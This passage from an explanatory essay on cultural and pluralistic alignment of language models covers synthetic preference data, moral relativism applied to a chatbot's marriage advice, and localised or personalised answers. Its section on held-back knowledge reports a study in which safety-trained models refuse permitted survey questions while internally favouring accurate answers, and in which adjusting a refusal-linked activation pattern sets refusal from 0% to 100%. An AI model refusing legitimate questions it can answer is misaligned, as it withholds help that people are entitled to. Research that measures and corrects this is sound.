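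PRISM-X provides some evidence about how well a language model can make such guesses. GPT-4o received each participant's demographic details, descriptions of their values and the four conversations they had held, then tried to rank the conversations as the participant had. It identified the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance and 69% using the participants' own ratings. Averaged over all participants, however, its rankings were very close to the human averages. Synthetic pairs may similarly capture a population's broad tendencies but be wrong about many of its members.

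Survey values also may not carry over to everyday requests, since the two World Values Survey axes did not explain differences between countries in the Community Alignment survey. PLURAL's pairs depend on a closer connection. The researchers could test this connection by showing a sample of the pairs to people who had answered the same survey questions and counting how often they chose the reply marked as preferred.

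CRISP's pairs are further removed from human choices, because people helped to compile the norms but an AI judge decided which answers followed them. Only CARE, PRISM-X and the other PRISM experiments trained models on people's judgments of the actual answers. Synthetic data can still help a developer who cannot recruit raters in Zimbabwe, if people there check the results.

### Knowledge that models hold back

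New preference data may have little effect if a model already knows how people in a country think but refuses to say so. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with 26 models and survey data from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. It compares 29 questions on subjects that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality and domestic violence, with 47 harmless ones. Models trained to follow instructions refused 24% of the sensitive questions and 12% of the harmless ones.

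The comparison was with the same model at an earlier stage of training. One version of the open model OLMo refused 9% of the sensitive questions after imitation training, 19% after preference training and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give, measured by their closeness to the national survey average, rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and then stayed there.

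When a model refused to answer a survey question, Zahraei and colleagues inferred its answer from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers at the start of its reply. These inferred answers scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the sensitive questions that models answered openly. The difference is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point survey question. It could arise because models refuse questions that are easier to get right, and it disappeared when the researchers used a broader set of 222 sensitive questions.

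A direct intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to refusal, and adjusting its strength could move the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. Removing the pattern led a model to give the answer that its internal probabilities had already favoured. For these questions, the obstacle was refusal, and hiring more Jordanian or Egyptian raters would not necessarily remove it.

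Refusal explains only some of the failures. The researchers classified 11 of the 29 sensitive questions as ones where models held back fairly accurate answers. On another nine, mostly about gender equality, models answered readily, but their answers were far from local opinion. New preference data would seem most likely to help with these nine, but PLURAL's training, which used survey answers on similar subjects, hardly changed its models' positions on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models' existing safety training may have limited the change, since matching opinion in some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work.

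## Arguments over treating one population's norms as universal

Researchers can measure what people prefer and how a model responds to training, but experiments cannot settle whether a developer should match local opinion when that would mean endorsing unequal rights. That decision also depends on whether any society's norms ought to apply everywhere.

Suppose a 27-year-old woman wants to marry a colleague, but her parents object. She asks a chatbot whether she should marry him anyway. Answer A tells her that the decision is hers. Answer B advises her to wait, try to win her parents over, and accept their refusal if she can't. Suppose also that most raters in one country choose A and most in another choose B.

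### Three separate claims

Someone who objects to training every chatbot on the first country's choices might be making any of these claims:

1. People in different societies have different norms.
2. No norm is correct for everyone.
3. A developer may not impose one society's norms on another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), which its author revised in 2026, calls strong versions of the first two descriptive and metaethical moral relativism. The third is a form of tolerance. People often treat the first claim as proof of the other two, but each step needs a further premise. The first step looks like this:

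- Premise: Most people in one society think an adult may marry against her parents' wishes, and most people in another think she may not.
- Conclusion: Neither view is correct for everyone.

Disagreement between two societies does not show that no view is correct for everyone, because one of the societies might be mistaken. To support that conclusion, we could add two premises. The first is that people in favourable circumstances would agree on any view that was correct for everyone. The philosopher David Wiggins defended a principle like this. The second is that these two societies would still disagree in such circumstances. This is a prediction about well-informed, careful people, so a dataset of hurried raters cannot confirm it.

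The step from the second claim to the third has a different gap:

- Premise: No norm about marriage is correct for everyone.
- Conclusion: A developer may not impose one society's norm about marriage on another.

This argument draws a conclusion about how a company should behave from a premise about which norms are correct. If no norm is correct for everyone, then neither is the norm that developers should be tolerant. In 1984 the philosopher David Wong proposed a principle that would connect the premise to the conclusion: we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. A developer who imposed Answer A would have to appeal to the value of independence, and a person who ranks family duty higher might have no reason to accept that. But Wong's principle is itself a moral norm, so a society that rejected it could accept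 relativism and still be intolerant.

One can also accept the third claim and reject the second. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that even if we discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason alone would probably not persuade everyone of it. Building the theory into AI would therefore impose it on people who reasonably disagree. How serious this objection is depends on what counts as imposing. A woman who dislikes Answer A can ignore it, but she could not ignore a law. The objection is stronger if most of the advice she can get comes from a few models that all give the same answer.

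### Mackie's argument from disagreement

In 1977, John Mackie published the best-known argument from moral disagreement to a conclusion about morality itself. He observed that moral codes vary between societies, historical periods and groups within a society. He argued that different ways of life explain this variation better than the theory that everyone perceives the same objective values but most people perceive them badly. He took this to support his view that there are no objective values.

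The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* describes Mackie's example of monogamy. He asked whether one culture could really have access to the moral facts about monogamy while another lacked it. He thought it more likely that monogamy developed in one place for other reasons and that people there came to approve of it. Similarly, raters who choose Answer B may do so because they grew up in families where parents help choose a spouse and later live with the couple.

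Mackie did not think that disagreement alone proves his conclusion, since scientists disagree too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) also points out that people could approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, as he suggests, whether or not there are moral facts about it. So his explanation shows at most that the variation gives us no reason to believe in moral facts, not that there are none.

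Moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral facts, have two main replies. One is that many disagreements come from error. People may lack evidence, have a personal interest in the outcome or not have thought carefully. For example, parents who expect their daughter to look after them and a daughter in love both have an interest in whom she marries. The other reply is that circumstances differ. Two societies could share the principle that adults should not ruin their families, yet disagree about defying parents because defiance does far more damage in one of them.

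Disagreements that neither reply can explain are hard to find. In 1954 Richard Brandt reported differences in basic moral attitudes between Hopi people and white Americans that he thought did not come from different factual beliefs. More recently, John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich cited psychologists' evidence that white Americans in the South accept violent responses to insults more readily than those in the North. They argued that neither side seems to be missing any facts, but acknowledged that their case is tentative. Critics reply that more systematic reflection might remove the difference. Philosophers do not agree on which influences count as errors (emotion is one disputed case), so nobody can say with confidence how much moral disagreement would remain without those errors.

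### What the raters disagree about

These replies are useful to a developer because raters who choose different answers to the woman's question may not disagree about values.

| Source of the difference | Raters who choose A | Raters who choose B | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Expect her parents to accept the marriage in time | Expect a permanent break | State how similar quarrels in her family ended |
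| Circumstances | Assume she can support herself | Assume she would lose her home | State her income and housing |
| Tone | Find B timid | Find A rude about her parents | Rewrite both answers in the same tone |
| Values | Think parents deserve a hearing but no veto | Think a daughter owes her parents obedience | See what difference remains |

Suppose 70% of raters in the second country choose B, but only 45% do when the prompt says that the woman has her own flat and a secure job. Much of the original difference then came from raters' assumptions about her life. A single model that asked about her situation before advising her could serve both countries better than two models with different norms. Any difference that remains after all these changes is the most likely to reflect a disagreement about values, though raters may still be imagining different details.

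Even the disagreement that remains may not be a true contradiction. Rovane (2015), in *Moral Dispute or Cultural Difference*, imagines an unmarried American, retired from Wall Street, who meets Anjali in a village in Punjab. Anjali's parents arranged her marriage when she was very young, and she thinks everyone must defer to their parents' wishes. The American denies this. Rovane argues that they are talking about different things, because Anjali means *katarvya*, special duties within an extended family, while the American means that parents have no right to dictate an adult's major decisions. On Rovane's account, each can be right about how to live in her own circumstances, and neither could simply adopt the other's way of life.

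Rovane admits that this is less convincing for practices such as honour killing, although a relativist could still argue that they violate the deeper principles of the societies where they occur. The account is also little help to someone who belongs to both worlds. If the woman asking the chatbot grew up in Birmingham with parents from Punjab, she may fully understand both ideas and still not know which she should follow.

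### Wong's pluralistic relativism

In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) describes experiencing this kind of conflict while growing up Chinese American in the Midwest. His mother thought responsibilities to family mattered more than the pursuit of happiness, and he half agreed with her. Wong holds a position he calls pluralistic relativism, which says that more than one morality is true, but not all are.

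In *Making An Effort To Understand*, Wong (2010) argues that people who disagree morally often share the same values but rank them differently. One of his examples is a 1992 study by Joan Miller and David Bersoff. All the U.S. participants thought it wrong to steal a train ticket, even if that was the only way to get to a best friend's wedding, while most of the Indian participants thought stealing it was morally required. But when lives were at stake, both groups tended to put justice before obligations to friends and family.

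Wong thinks morality is a cultural invention that helps people cooperate and live worthwhile lives, and he uses this purpose to explain both why moral codes vary and why the variation has limits. A code that offered nothing in return for cooperation would fail, because most people are partly self-interested. A code that neglected families would also fail, because people depend on close relationships to develop self-esteem and the ability to plan their lives. Many codes meet these conditions, including some that give parents a large say in marriage and some that give them very little. A code that let parents force a daughter to marry by threatening her would probably not meet them, since it would sacrifice her chance of a worthwhile life.

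A universalist could accept nearly all of this and still deny that it is relativism, because there may be one true principle, such as "preserve the family unless the cost to one member is too great", that gives different answers in different conditions. Wong replies that two groups in the same conditions could still rank family and independence differently, and that each group's own ranking helps determine what is true for its members.

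That reply raises the problem of which group counts. A review of Wong's 2006 book *Natural Moralities* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a few Confucian families in the mostly individualistic United States. If what is true for these families depends on the wider society's norms, their own values are mistaken merely because they are outnumbered. If it depends on their Confucian tradition, someone still has to say what happens when that tradition conflicts with the wider society's norms, since the families belong to both groups. Making it depend on each person's particular mix of groups would come close to giving everyone a private morality, which Wong wants to avoid. So even if pluralistic relativism is correct, a developer could not work out the right advice for the woman from her nationality.

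Wong does think every adequate morality should include what he calls accommodation, which means living peacefully with people whose morality differs, learning from them and looking for compromises that preserve relationships. Accommodation would favour an answer that helped the woman talk to her parents, whatever she decided.

### A shared core of rights

Developers have to choose a policy while these arguments continue. One proposal is to build in only the principles that nearly everyone accepts. Gabriel takes this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "overlapping consensus" to describe people accepting the same principles for different religious or philosophical reasons. Human rights are the main candidate. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred and others because rights reduce suffering, and scholars have found justifications for them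 in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) treats human rights as a baseline to which developers can add local values. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) defends a smaller core of basic protections and argues that many countries recognise them under names such as constitutional or fundamental rights. Anthropologists have also recorded widely shared moral rules, which suggests that some common ground exists.

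In the marriage case, the core would settle some questions. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights requires the free and full consent of both spouses, so a chatbot should not help parents force their daughter into a marriage. But the woman's parents are only refusing their approval, and neither Answer A nor Answer B violates her rights. Gabriel recognises this limit, noting that rights against harm have wide support but leave many decisions open, while rights to goods such as education and health care give more guidance but have less support in practice.

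Critics also worry that powerful people will choose the core values and call them universal. In 1947, during the United Nations debate on human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's. Gabriel finds a similar problem in AI ethics. A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI principles found that they converged on five themes, including fairness and privacy. But companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. The meaning of the principles also varied between documents.

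A defender can reply that a principle's origin does not show that other people reject it. A daughter in a country that had no part in drafting the Universal Declaration may still want its protection against forced marriage. Gabriel thinks a real consensus would have to include people from many cultures, give concrete guidance and keep their support once they had seen the principles in practice. By that standard, he thinks it may be too early to speak of a consensus on AI.

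Gabriel also considers Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. People who did not know whether they would be the daughter or the parents would have good reason to protect both from violence, but they would find it harder to agree on how much a parent's disappointment should count. Whoever carries out the thought experiment might also mistake local assumptions for what anyone would choose.

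### Three forms of pluralism

A model could instead reflect the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways to do this. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", a political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked. A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do.

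An Overton pluralistic reply to the woman might explain the case for marrying now, the case for waiting, and the case for asking a trusted relative to mediate. The danger is false balance, in which a model presents a weak or harmful view as equal to the others. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, although they note that language models struggle to do this. Someone must also decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count any view that has suggestive evidence or that a significant part of the population agrees with, so "she must obey" could qualify in one country but not in another.

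Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures of such a reply. Coverage is the share of people's views that the reply includes, and validity is the share of the views in the reply that people support. Suppose people hold four views about the woman's situation, and a model's reply includes three views, two of which match. Its coverage is 50% and its validity is 67%. A model could raise coverage by listing every view it can generate, but validity would fall.

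Developers can now train a model directly to give several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained this way, whereas an earlier system combined the output of several community-specific models. However, Wu and Bodhwani surveyed research up to October 2026 and found no eligible study of Overton pluralism that defined the range of views separately for countries or smaller groups.

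Distributional pluralism suits research better than advice. If 70% of a population would tell the woman to wait, a distributional model would tell her to wait 70% of the time and to go ahead 30% of the time. That is useful for simulating a survey, but her advice would depend on chance. Such a model would also repeat harmful opinions if they were common. Sorensen and colleagues suggest removing unreasonable answers first, but again someone would have to decide what is reasonable.

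### Adapting answers to each country

A developer could steer a model towards the norms of the user's country. Gabriel sees the appeal of aligning AI with the principles of justice that a society endorses, because people would then live under principles they had accepted. Researchers also often group people by country. Of the 38 combinations of aim and population that Wu and Bodhwani counted in the eligible studies, 17 concerned countries or regions.

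The main objection to localisation is that it can entrench a majority's power over minorities. The majority within each country would prevail, as happens within each group when a developer conditions a reward model on the rater's group. A daughter who disagreed with that majority would get the same advice from the chatbot as from her relatives. Gabriel argues that neither control of a territory nor widespread support for an oppressive practice gives anyone the right to decide how AI is used there. He adds that societies would still come into conflict even if each followed decent principles of its own, and that a global technology may be hard to divide by country.

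Supporters of localisation could reply that the country's norms should only be a default, that basic rights should limit them, and that users should be able to choose another perspective. This protects the woman better, provided she knows about the option and can use it safely. It also takes the final say away from the national majority.

Even as a default, country is a poor proxy for culture. Languages and religions cross borders, most countries contain several of each, and people in the same country often differ more from each other than country averages do. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model with broad categories can stereotype the people in them. A model told that the woman is Indian might respond as if her parents expect an arranged marriage, when they actually object because her colleague has large debts.

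Wu and Bodhwani suggest a way to detect this kind of exaggeration, by comparing the model's answers with people's answers before and after steering:

improvement = distance from people's answers before steering − distance after steering

Suppose 60% of people in a country say that the woman should defer to her parents. A model gives that answer 30% of the time when it isn't told the country and 95% of the time when it is. The gap between the model and the population grows from 30 percentage points to 35, so the improvement is −5. Naming the country changed the model's answers substantially but made them less accurate. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing models on questions that different groups answer similarly, because a model that gives different answers for those groups is relying on stereotypes.

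A user's country is more useful as a guide to facts. The woman may need to know how to register a marriage without her parents' help, or whether a court would protect her from threats. A chatbot can give the answers that apply in her country without assuming anything about her values.

### Adapting answers to each person

Personalisation avoids national stereotypes by learning what each user wants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes both personalisation and adapting models to cultures as kinds of steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a separate aim, because predicting one person's preferences does not show that a model represents a population's disagreements. A personalised model might draw on the woman's earlier conversations about how much she values her independence and her parents' approval.

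The same model might also talk to her father. If he believes that a daughter must obey and asks how to stop her from leaving the house, a model that follows his preferences would help him. Gabriel uses cases like this to argue that preferences have no automatic authority. People sometimes want to control or hurt others, or want things that harm themselves. They also adapt to hardship, as the economist Amartya Sen observed, and may ask for little because they have never had reason to hope for more. For this reason, a woman who has never been allowed to make an important decision might say she prefers to obey.

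One reply is that a model should follow the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This would help if the father wrongly believed that the colleague was a criminal, but not if he knew all the facts and still wanted control. A developer judging which preferences are adapted might also assume that no free woman would choose to defer to her parents, and so reimpose the first country's norms.

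The more common reply is to set limits. Sorensen and colleagues favour models that users can steer within an acceptable range. Such a model would let the woman choose a traditional adviser but would refuse to help her father confine her. Setting the limits raises the same question as writing a shared core, although it requires agreement only on what to forbid.

### Norms for the role of an assistant

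Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the assumption that AI alignment should aim to satisfy preferences, whether one person's or everyone's. They argue that preferences do not fully represent people's values and that theories of rational choice do not determine which preferences are morally acceptable. They would instead align each AI system with standards for its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards.

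According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), RLHF already partly judges a system by the standards of its role. Raters often apply criteria for a good assistant, such as the customer-service standard that OpenAI gave its early labellers, and these criteria may differ from their own preferences. Under an approach based on such standards, raters' choices between answers would still be evidence of how well a system performs its role, but they would no longer define the role.

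The advantage in the marriage case is that people who disagree about marriage might still agree on how an assistant should respond. They could accept that an assistant should ask whether the woman is safe, find out what she has already tried, explain the likely consequences and leave the decision to her. Patients and doctors of different religions reach similar agreements about how a doctor should behave.

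But leaving the decision to her is already close to Answer A. In a community where people expect an adviser to speak like an elder, a chatbot that lists options and declines to judge may seem evasive, or even on the daughter's side. Negotiating a standard could also reproduce existing inequalities. If fathers and religious leaders spoke for a community, the standard might require an assistant to support parental authority.

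Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer the first objection, because they expect many AI systems with different roles. A religious organisation could offer a chatbot that gives firm advice about marriage, as long as its users knew what they were choosing. The second objection is harder to answer, because the fairness of the standards depends on who negotiates them. *Positive Alignment* asks how communities with different ideas of a good life can be the true authors of the models that serve them. In this case, daughters as well as parents would need to help write the standards, and would need a way to object without their families finding out.
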